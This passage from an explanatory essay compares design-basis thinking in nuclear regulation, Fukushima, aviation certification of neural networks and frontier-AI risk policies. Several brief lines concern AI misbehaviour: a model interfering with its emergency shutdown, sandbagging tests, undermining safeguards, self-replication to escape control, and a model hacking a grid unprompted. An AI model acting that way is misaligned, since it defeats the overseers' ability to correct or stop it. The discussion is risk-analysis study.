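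The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in an NRC (2026) press release that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones focus on "credible risks" without compromising security. In the proposal, the NRC argues that modern sensors can detect intruders better than a person can under the lighting the current rule requires, and that guard forces have decades of experience. It adds that designers of new reactors can build in protection that older plants had to add later, and that some new designs have no conventional core for an attacker to damage. Existing plants could keep their present arrangements, and the NRC says they would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage.

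The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the changes are meant simply to save plant owners money. Its main objection is that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that caused a worse release than the Three Mile Island accident. Lyman adds that the NRC would not regard a deliberate meltdown of that severity as radiological sabotage. The group also doubts that local police could replace trained guards, because police have other duties, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. It welcomes one proposed change, stronger protection against theft of certain nuclear fuels that could be useful for making weapons.

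The objection about meltdowns follows from the dose limits, since the radiation that escaped at Three Mile Island was far below them. Whether this is a serious weakness depends on the reactor. For a design that can't release much radioactivity whatever attackers do, guarding against core damage may waste money. At a large conventional reactor, the current objective requires guards to stop the attack before the core melts, so the containment remains as a backup if analysts have underestimated the attackers. An operator who relies on the containment to meet the dose limit gives up some of that backup. Clifford Beck's case for independent lines of defence is stronger here, because attackers may also try to damage the containment.

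The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026. The rule was still a proposal on 1 September, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 12 January 2027 as the expected date for the final rule.

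## Fukushima and planning beyond the design basis, 2011 to 2026

The NRC drew up its list of attackers largely from past attacks, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) similarly used past waves to choose the design tsunami for its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast. It originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 m, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO recalculated the height as 5.7 m, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers that starts from the largest earthquakes known to have struck each stretch of coast. It raised the figure to 6.1 m in 2009. On 11 March 2011 the water around the reactor buildings reached 14 to 15 m.

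### The 2008 estimate

TEPCO's own engineers had calculated a height of 15.7 m three years earlier, starting from a 2002 forecast by a government earthquake research body. In 1896 an earthquake farther north had caused a tsunami that killed about 22,000 people. The forecast held that a similar earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep-sea fault zone that runs past Fukushima. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any particular stretch. The civil engineers' method did not place such an earthquake off Fukushima because there was no record of one there.

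A 6% chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. The Delta Committee had planned for a sea level twenty times less likely.

TEPCO's staff presented the figure in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive. In July he decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the forecast, and to keep using the society's existing method in the meantime. The staff thought a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Muto had some reason to doubt the forecast, because the forecasters had rated their own confidence in the location and probability as low. But a task force that TEPCO set up after the accident said the company had also failed to act on severe accidents because managers feared that admitting the need for stronger measures would force them to shut plants down. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7 m figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

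Japanese courts later had to decide whether the forecast was credible enough to require action. Criminal courts acquitted Muto and two other executives, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 2025. In a shareholders' lawsuit, a Tokyo court found in 2022 that the forecast was reliable enough and ordered four executives to pay about 13 trillion yen. A higher court reversed that judgment in 2025.

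Although the 2008 calculation gave a height close to that of the 2011 tsunami, it did not predict that tsunami. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake broke several stretches of the fault at once, which the forecasters had not expected. The calculation had put the worst flooding at the southern end of the site, but the wave came over the whole eastern seafront. In a 2022 case about the government's liability, the Supreme Court concluded that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, partly because TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight. Watertight doors, or a generator and its switchgear on higher ground, could have helped even if nobody had predicted the wave's exact height or direction.

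### The cliff edge

A cliff-edge effect is a sudden, large increase in harm caused by a small change in conditions. Fukushima Daiichi had one, because slightly higher water could disable almost everything at the plant. The Delta Committee did not expect one behind its dikes.

The earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The largest wave arrived about 50 minutes later. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 m above the sea, and their seawater cooling pumps stood much lower. The table shows, in simplified form, how different water levels would affect those four reactors after the loss of outside power.

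| Water level | What stops working | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 6 m | Nothing essential | Generators, seawater pumps, batteries |
| About 6 to 10 m | Seawater pumps, and the six diesel generators that need them for cooling | Two air-cooled generators, switchgear, batteries |
| Well above 10 m | All usable alternating-current power, and most of the batteries | Some batteries and steam-driven pumps, for a limited time |

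Having more than one generator didn't help, because seawater cut off power from all of them, a common-cause failure. The six water-cooled generators were all in basements that flooded. The two air-cooled generators stood above the water in another building and survived, but their switchgear was in a basement that also flooded, so they could not supply the reactors.

Operators now had to cool the reactors in the dark, with few working instruments. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Under Japanese safety guidance from 1990, designers did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating-current power, because somebody could be expected to repair the power lines or the generators. Two judgements about what was credible had therefore proved wrong, one about tsunamis and one about power loss.

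### What regulators added

Nourbakhsh's *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* explains that, before Fukushima, the US NRC had mostly tried to make severe accidents less likely and had few direct requirements for coping with one. After the accident, regulators in many countries asked for more, using three main ideas.

The IAEA's 2012 design standard already included *design extension conditions*, and the agency revised the standard in 2016 in light of the accident. These conditions are accidents worse than design-basis accidents, but designers must still consider them and keep any radioactive releases within acceptable limits. They include combinations of failures that don't seriously damage the fuel, such as the loss of both outside power and the emergency generators, and accidents in which the core melts.

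The standard of proof is lower for a design extension condition than for a design-basis accident. For a design-basis accident, analysts use pessimistic assumptions, assume a single additional failure, and count only equipment built to the strictest safety standards. For a design extension condition, they may use their best estimate of what would happen and count other equipment, provided it can work in the conditions the accident creates. They also do not normally have to assume a further failure. Without this lower standard, designers would have to duplicate the equipment for every severe accident, which would amount to expanding the design basis.

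Some accidents would release so much radioactivity, or release it so quickly, that evacuation could not protect people in time. The IAEA wants designers to *practically eliminate* such accidents. To do so, designers must show that the necessary conditions are physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. Under IAEA guidance, a calculated frequency below some cut-off is not enough by itself. A designer might argue, for instance, that hydrogen cannot explode inside a containment filled with nitrogen because there is too little oxygen.

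Reactor vessel rupture is harder to eliminate. Designers mostly rely on careful manufacture and inspection, as they did in the 1960s, though the IAEA now asks for better evidence.

American plants adopted a more practical measure, called FLEX, after the NRC ordered them in March 2012 to prepare for events beyond the design basis. Planners assume that every reactor on a site has lost alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. Operators first use installed batteries and steam-driven pumps. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in more from depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver within about a day. Each site normally keeps enough portable sets for all its reactors, plus one spare.

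FLEX equipment can be ordinary commercial machinery. The operator has to show that staff can move, connect and start it before the batteries run out, which is partly a test of people and timing. The equipment gives less certainty than a permanently installed pump, but it covers many causes of failure, including some that nobody has listed.

The equipment must also survive whatever disabled the plant. NRC staff wanted operators to protect it against the earthquake and flood hazards recalculated after Fukushima, some of which were larger than before. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to require protection only against the hazards in each plant's existing design basis, leaving the newer estimates to case-by-case review. A flood a metre above the old limit could therefore reach both the installed and the portable generators, unless the operator had chosen to do more. An emergency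 shutdown for an AI system would have a similar weakness if the model could interfere with it.

### Was the limit wrong, or was it wrong to rely on a limit?

James Acton and Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that TEPCO and its regulator had fallen short of international practice in assessing tsunamis. On this view, a design basis is a sound tool, but TEPCO's assumed tsunami height was too low. The Tokai plant, farther south, is evidence for this view. Its owner had begun raising a wall around the seawater pumps from 4.9 m to 6.1 m after the local government revised its tsunami estimate. The 2011 wave reached about 5.4 m. Water got in through an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one pump, but the other two kept their generators running.

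The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, also survived the tsunami, which reached about 13 m there. Its owner had estimated a tsunami of only about 3 m when it planned the first reactor, but built at 14.8 m. The large margin above the estimate saved the plant, although people often cite Onagawa as an example of a limit set well.

Others object to relying on any limit. John Downer, whose explanation of airliner safety appeared earlier, argued in 2014 that blaming a particular mistake at Fukushima lets experts keep trusting the same kind of calculation elsewhere. A list can also discourage people from preparing for what it omits. The 1990 guidance on power loss openly discouraged such preparation, and TEPCO's fear that extra precautions would look like an admission of danger discouraged it too.

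Fukushima Daini, a few miles south of Daiichi, shows how preparation and improvisation can help after an event exceeds a plant's design limit. The plant was designed for a wave of 5.2 m, but one of about 9 m hit it and knocked out most of its seawater pumps. One outside power line survived, and workers laid about 9 km of heavy cable by hand to get pumps running again. All four reactors were safely shut down within four days.

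TEPCO had a better tsunami estimate, and using it could have saved Daiichi. The first argument therefore explains this accident well, but it is weaker as advice for preventing the next one, because nobody knows in advance which limit is wrong. Critics of limits still need them for some purposes, since an engineer has to know how high to put the spare generator.

Nourbakhsh reports that an NRC task force proposed a compromise in 2011, keeping defence in depth as the main principle while adding explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. A separate group led by an NRC commissioner recommended a "design-enhancement category" for such accidents. In 2014, the commissioners declined to create a general category and instead kept adding requirements for particular problems.

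### Part 53: accidents chosen from a risk analysis

In March 2026 the NRC finished a new set of licensing rules called Part 53. Developers can choose these rules or still use the older Parts 50 and 52 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

Under the older rules, applicants generally start from a standard list of accidents that the NRC compiled for large light-water reactors. Some of these accidents make little sense for other designs. For example, a reactor cooled by low-pressure molten salt cannot lose its coolant in a burst of steam. Under Part 53, applicants derive the list from their own design. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* guides them through finding what could start an accident, tracing how it might develop, and selecting the events the licence will cover.

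The NRC's new licensing framework keeps design-basis accidents and the 25 rem dose limit. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that for other events, applicants must show defence in depth and an appropriate level of safety using comprehensive measures of risk. This partly answers Okrent's objection to Farmer's curve, because applicants have to add up the risks.

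Supporters say the old process discouraged new reactors. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* counts only two that became operational under it in nearly 40 years, though high construction costs and weak demand also kept the number low. The new framework requires a lot of analysis, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* warns that applicants need robust risk models and that delays in building them could cancel out the time saved. New designs also have the least operating experience to put into such models, so the Lewis panel's complaint that nobody can list every accident applies more strongly to them than to the reactors the panel examined.

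### The July 2026 licensing proposal

A broader NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed in July 2026. It would also change the older rules, which cover the reactors now running. Like the June security proposal, it carries out President Trump's May 2025 order that the NRC focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". For the first time, the general definitions for reactor licensing would include both "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event". Each definition depends on how often the event that starts an accident, such as a pipe break, is likely to happen.

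This creates three groups. NRC slides from a public meeting in August outline how analysts would treat each one:

- For events above the higher frequency threshold, they would use traditional conservative methods.
- For rarer events that are still credible, they could assume realistic conditions and that all equipment works unless the initiating event disables it. They would have to examine important uncertainties and cliff-edge effects.
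- Events below the lower threshold would need no analysis, unless a regulation specifically requires it.

The exception would keep station blackouts and failed shutdowns on the list, since both already have their own rules. The NRC had considered making them design-basis events, but decided from experience that operators could handle them adequately under less demanding requirements. The exception would also keep an analysis, derived from the 1962 siting rule, of a large escape of radioactivity from the fuel. Designers would still have to plan for a serious release even if they had screened out some of the events that might cause one.

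Current criteria require applicants to analyse a control rod being thrown out of the core or falling from it. The proposal would also let them substitute a reactivity accident that suits their design. Another provision would let them propose replacing fixed acceptance criteria, such as a temperature limit, with alternatives if they showed the same level of safety.

Mike Franovich, the incoming head of the NRC's research office, argued for thresholds before the ACRS in *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026). He said that staff and applicants spent much of their time debating whether a new design needed exemptions from old requirements, and that thresholds would make reviews more predictable. Rasmussen's finding that large pipe breaks added little to the total risk gives the argument some support. The NRC estimates that the whole package of 17 sets of changes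 would save $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7% a year, or $1.26 billion at 3%.

Earlier critics would have recognised two weaknesses in a threshold on initiating events. The threshold stays the same however bad the accident could become, whereas aircraft certifiers require the worst failures to be the rarest. It also applies to each event separately, as Farmer's curve did. Nourbakhsh notes that people have interpreted "credible" as more often than once in a million years. If that were the lower threshold, an applicant could leave out fifty unrelated events that each happened once in two million years, even though one of the fifty would happen about every 40,000 years. The NRC's draft guidance covers how to group events, which should limit deliberate splitting of one event into several rarer ones, but grouping cannot help when the events are unrelated.

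The NRC set thresholds for initiating events rather than complete accident sequences because sequences would usually need a full risk assessment, which the older rules do not require of everyone. It also put the numerical thresholds in guidance rather than in the regulation. Applicants can therefore justify a different approach without seeking an exemption, but the line between credible and incredible will have less legal force than if it were in the rule.

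A numerical threshold would not have settled the argument inside TEPCO either. The government's forecast gave the large tsunami a probability of 1 in 500 per year, which would have put it well inside almost any design basis. The civil engineers' method gave a much lower wave because it assumed that the kind of earthquake needed to cause the large tsunami would not occur off Fukushima. Engineers would still have had to decide which estimate to believe, and a numerical rule might have made the lower estimate look more objective than it was.

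The public comment period ended on 31 August 2026. The NRC then expected to publish the final rule in December, though its chairman had told reporters that the commissioners might not review it until early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

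## Learned components under aviation and nuclear rules, 2018 to 2026

A frequency threshold helps only if engineers can estimate frequencies, as they can for pipes and pumps from long failure records. Aircraft certifiers gave up on failure rates for software, and instead check how carefully people turned written requirements into code. Neural networks suit neither method, because they don't wear out like pumps and nobody wrote the rules they follow.

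### A runway sign and a miss rate

A camera system might warn pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. If the system were ordinary software, an engineer could trace the requirement to detect the sign to particular lines of code, but in a neural network the requirement can be traced only to a large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on a draft standard, identifies this lack of traceability as a main gap in current certification. Level C software testing requires running every statement in the program, which would reveal very little here because the same few lines of arithmetic process every image.

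Engineers can measure how often the network is wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a permitted error rate for such a detector from an aircraft's safety target. Losing the warning is a minor failure condition, so it may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree allots 4 in 10,000 per flight to the network's misses, which Pai halves to 2 in 10,000 because an average flight passes two of these signs.

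The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them. If six were enough, and the network missed the sign in 12% of images, the system would overlook a sign only about 1.6 times in 10,000, provided the network's mistakes were independent. But successive images of one sign look alike. If glare made the network miss the sign in all 12 images or none, the system would overlook 12% of signs, 600 times the permitted rate.

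The minor rating also depends on pilots looking for the signs themselves, as they are supposed to. Boeing's rating of MCAS similarly relied on pilots. If crews came to depend on the warning, its loss might deserve a more severe rating.

A measured error rate also depends on the inputs the network receives. A trained network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so Pai defines its failure probability as the total probability of receiving an input that it gets wrong. Suppose a detector misses 1 sign in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 10 in fog. If 1% of the test images show fog, it will miss about 0.2% of the signs in the test. At an airport with fog 30% of the time, the same detector would miss about 3%.

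### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began working with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, to address these problems. Their first joint study, in 2020, proposed "learning assurance", according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. A second study followed, and EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* records that the agency used findings from both in the first guidance it released for comment, in April 2021.

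Learning assurance extends the usual development checks to data and training. Developers must show that they collected suitable data, kept the test data separate from the training data, and verified the trained network. They must then verify it again on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a network to run on a different chip can change its outputs.

Learning assurance depends on the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the component must work. For the sign detector, it might include taxiing speeds up to 30 knots, distances up to 85 m, and specified weather and light. The data must represent that domain. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, call such definitions central to learning assurance but point out that developers have little guidance on how to write them.

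Much like a design basis, an operational design domain limits what the component must handle, and it can be incomplete in the same way. Engineers will think of fog and low sun but may miss a puddle that reflects the sign upside down. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that an AI system outside its domain may make up an answer without alerting the user.

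EASA published the second issue of its guidance, the concept paper, in March 2024. In it, EASA initially accepts learned components only at assurance level C or below, so they may contribute to major or minor failure conditions but not to hazardous or catastrophic ones. The agency says it set this limit because it has little experience applying the guidance and because nobody has an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. It plans to revisit the limit.

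The draft joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart EUROCAE, has the same limit. It covers only supervised learning, in which people label the training examples with the right answers, and only networks that stop learning before they enter service. The first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target.

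| Document | Position in autumn 2026 | Severity open to learned components |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published March 2024 | Minor and major |
| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending | Limited at first |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, with publication due by 31 December 2026 | Minor and major |

The rules EASA proposed in November 2025 set general requirements. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, the agency put out for comment its next concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning and operations with no human present in more depth than before. The EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, lists a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

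The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods and does not set certification requirements. It favours starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports American research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

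For learned components, the regulators are combining two methods they had kept separate for software. Pai expects them to require both a development level and a numerical target. The combination is awkward. The committee's slides describe a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equate its safety with performance above a threshold, which means accepting some wrong answers.

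The pilots' association wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA is more accommodating in its concept paper. It expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain a network fully, and lets them cover the remaining risk with a monitor and a conventional backup. But developers cannot use a monitor to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

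### How much a test can guarantee

In its guidance, EASA asks developers for generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how often a network will be wrong on new inputs, given how it did on the examples already seen. Each limit holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

For a network tested on n fresh examples, a standard bound at 95% confidence is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

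With a million test images, the last term is about 0.0012. If the network got 100 of them wrong, its true error rate could be as high as 13 in 10,000. A formula designed for rare errors lowers that limit to about 1.2 in 10,000.

Bounds that use the training data are much weaker, because training selects one network from an enormous number of candidates and some candidates will fit the data by luck. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, there is a better than even chance that somebody gets ten heads, which doesn't make that person good at tossing heads. To allow for luck, the bound adds the logarithm of the number of candidates, N:

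true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

A small network with 100,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2^800,000 possible versions, so ln N is about 555,000. The table compares these bounds with the limit for catastrophic failures, 1 in a billion flight hours, on the generous assumption that the network makes only one decision per hour.

| Result on one million examples | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Multiple of the catastrophic limit |
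|---|---|---|
| No errors on the training data | 53% | 530 million |
| 100 errors on fresh test data | 1.2 in 10,000 | 120,000 |
| No errors on fresh test data | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |

The last row is the 3/n rule. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds for training data, but a separate test usually gives a more useful figure.

All three rows also assume that the test examples are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as in service, an assumption the foggy airport violates. For major failure conditions, where the limit is 1 in 100,000 hours, 300,000 suitable examples without an error would be enough. The regulators' ceiling at level C is therefore close to what testing can support.

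### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof can sometimes establish what testing can't. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers precomputed a score for every possible instruction in every combination of positions and speeds, and the system picks the one with the best score.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains that people wanted a neural network for this task to save memory. The raw scores for this family of systems fill hundreds of gigabytes. Even after being cut down by a factor of about 180, a table for ACAS Xu's horizontal manoeuvres takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Small networks can reproduce most of the table in much less space.

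Unlike a sign detector, this network has a complete specification, because the right answer is whatever the table contains. It also has only a handful of inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and its speed.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about small neural networks, and applied it to ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One property concerned whether the network could ever output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close ahead and approaching. Each unit in these networks either passes on a signal or outputs zero. Reluplex splits the problem into cases according to which units output zero, and searches for an input that would violate the property. If it rules out every case, the property holds for every input it covers, including untested ones.

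The number of cases can double with each additional unit, so the method becomes impractical for large networks. Reluplex also checked only selected properties, not whether the networks agreed with the table everywhere. A later comparison that Christensen and colleagues cite found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

A "safety net" avoids part of this difficulty. Engineers compare the network with the table and store every table entry that the network gets wrong. In flight, the computer checks the stored entries first and uses the network only if it finds no match. An earlier version checked 304,000 regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time remaining before the conflict. The networks in that study agreed with the table about 95% of the time.

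Christensen and colleagues checked every point in the tables of two simplified systems. Their best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the stored corrections made the combined system right at every point. That is a much stronger result than a test score, but it has three important limits:

- The check covers only the points in the table. If the network is right at 1,000 feet and at 1,100 feet, it could still be wrong at 1,050.
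- The simplified horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.
- A network that copies the table perfectly also copies any mistake in it. Nobody has proved that the table's advice will prevent every collision.

Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong instruction could lead to a catastrophic emergency. If EASA classed a wrong instruction as catastrophic, the current ceiling would exclude even this network.

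The method does not transfer to a camera either. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible greyscale images has about 24,000 digits, and no table lists which of them show a "No Entry" sign.

### Adding a monitor

A conventional monitor can catch some of a network's mistakes. Take a network that looks for obstacles on a runway and misses 1 in 10,000. A separate radar alarm, running ordinary software, misses 1 in 1,000. An aircraft meets an obstacle once in 100 flight hours, and it crashes if both systems miss it. With independent failures, the crash rate is

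1/100 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

which just meets the catastrophic limit.

If a tenth of the network's misses happen in rain so heavy that the radar also misses the obstacle, both systems fail together in at least 1 in 100,000 encounters.

| Arrangement | Obstacles missed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million hours |
| With radar, independent misses | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion hours |
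| With radar, a tenth of the network's misses shared | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 9.9 million hours |
| The same, with a radar that misses ten times less often | 1 in 99,900 | 1 in 10 million hours |

The shared cause makes a crash about 100 times more likely, and a better radar hardly helps unless it also works in the rain. Engineers could try to measure the overlap, but they would need about 30 million encounters without a joint miss to show that the pair misses no more than 1 obstacle in 10 million. At one encounter per 100 hours, that is three billion flight hours, the same number needed to test ordinary flight software to the catastrophic limit.

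### Trusting the monitor

Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this calculation by giving the network no credit. On their strictest approach, a guard simple enough for engineers to analyse completely must meet the safety target by itself. In the runway example, the radar alone would have to miss no more than 1 obstacle in 10 million. The system would then meet the target however often the network was wrong, and nobody would need to know whether the network and the radar fail together.

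*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) uses automatic emergency braking in a car as an example of a guard. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a few equations determine when the car must brake. Engineers can make a strong case for such a guard within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

A guard this simple can't tell a cardboard box from a concrete block, so the car may brake hard for something it could have driven over and be hit from behind. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate system that also uses machine learning. It might detect an unidentified object early and change lanes, so the emergency brake is rarely needed. Because the brake still provides the guarantee, the intermediate system can be less reliable. But the brake doesn't protect against other dangers, such as a car approaching from the side, each of which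 would need its own guard.

The approach is much weaker when the guard has to interpret what its sensors detect. Radar can detect a solid object ahead but can't read a "No Entry" sign, and a guard that can read signs would probably contain another neural network. Using different designs and training data for the two networks would probably help, but Bloomfield and Rushby admit that engineers have difficulty showing by how much in a particular case.

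Large language models are harder still to guard, partly because their developers don't know what people will use them for. Some of their outputs are easy to check. If a model writes a program and a proof that it meets its specification, a simple proof checker can reject a mistake without any information about the model. A guard could also check that a bolt-tightening figure in a maintenance instruction is within the manual's range. But no simple guard can detect that a plausible explanation of an engine failure is misleading, because that requires knowledge of engines.

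Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the problem to language models having no model of the world. That claim is open to dispute, but the difficulty with guards doesn't depend on it, because a model that understood engines very well could still give a misleading explanation, and the error might be harder to detect.

### Advice to the British nuclear regulator

In March 2026 Adelard, a safety consultancy, gave similar advice to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) finds that AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do, and that their opaque decisions make hazards very difficult to analyse. It recommends examining the whole system around an AI component, including the people, before analysing the component itself. The report advises the regulator on its route map for adopting AI and sets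 no rules for plants.

The agreement with Bloomfield and Rushby is not independent confirmation, because Bloomfield listed Adelard as one of his employers in 2024. The report is anonymous.

Adelard sees more promise in uses such as design and maintenance, where people may be able to check the output before anyone relies on it. A network that picks out possible cracks in inspection images is easier to accommodate than one that controls a pump, although an engineer who reviews only the images it flags will not see the cracks it missed. The report mostly assumes that a system stops learning before it enters service. Otherwise the operator would have to show that every change the system might make to itself was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. EASA rules out learning during operation for now.

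Where no automatic monitor is good enough, Adelard expects plant operators to supervise the AI and recognise when it is going wrong. They would have to diagnose faults in a system whose reasoning they can't inspect, possibly while dealing with a problem in the plant. EASA (2026) warns in a conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in MCAS within seconds, and MCAS was far simpler than a neural network.

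## How AI companies and governments choose which dangers to plan for, 2023 to 2026

AI companies and governments choose a few kinds of disaster and ask whether a model could cause one or help somebody else to. These choices amount to the list in a design basis, although few of the people making them use that term. They start from disasters because the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use in advance. People use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and book holidays. An engineer assessing a runway-sign detector, by contrast, can start from the detector's single job and work out what happens when it fails.

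The list of dangers to plan for took shape in 2023, when the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as risks to manage. It was published before a summit on AI safety that November, and the government also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had published policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

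Plans have mostly left out societal harms since then. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes three usual groups of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI has published the most explicit screening rule. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a danger becomes a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, if it passes five tests:

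- It is plausible, meaning that somebody can describe a chain of causes leading from an AI model to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so testers can build evaluations that closely follow the relevant ability.
- It is severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- It is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
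- The harm is instantaneous or irremediable.

Three categories passed: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

None of the tests is a frequency threshold. The plausibility test is looser than the AEC's idea of a credible accident, because a burst reactor vessel, which the AEC left out as too unlikely, would have passed it.

The measurability test excludes more dangers. If OpenAI thinks a danger could be severe but it doesn't yet meet the other tests, the company may study it as a "research category", without the same thresholds. In April 2025 these categories included a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, to undermine safeguards, and to "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. This is practical because a threshold that nobody can measure won't trigger anything. But being hard to measure doesn't make a danger less likely, and a misaligned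 model would need several of these abilities to escape control.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are also a research category. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a general reason for treating them differently from biological and cyber risks, which is that physical barriers and mature security already protect nuclear materials and facilities. Someone who learns from an AI model how a bomb works would still need to get the plutonium. AI companies are therefore relying partly on the nuclear industry's guards and fences, much as nuclear operators rely on the armed forces to deal with enemy states.

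OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same revision and now deals with it through other policies. The European Union included harmful manipulation on its list that July, and Google added it in September, so organisations with access to much the same evidence chose different dangers to plan for.

For each tracked category, OpenAI sets a level of ability at which safeguards become compulsory. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training in a relevant field create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached this level. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the safeguards in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025): training the model to refuse or answer safely, classifiers that monitor conversations, and action against users' accounts.

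The acceptance criterion, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is much vaguer than the threshold. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards meet it, and OpenAI's leaders decide, with oversight from a committee of the board. A reactor designer can calculate a dose and compare it with 25 rem, but OpenAI has no comparable figure for how many novices may get past the safeguards.

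The company may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly announces the change and judges that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This has some logic, because safeguards on one model prevent less harm when another will give the same help. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

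### Misuse and misalignment

Suppose a model is good enough at hacking to shut down a power grid. A criminal might persuade it to do so, which would be misuse, or the model might do it without anyone asking, which would be misalignment. The two call for different defences. Checking customers' identities may stop the criminal, but it won't stop a model that already has access to the AI company's computers.

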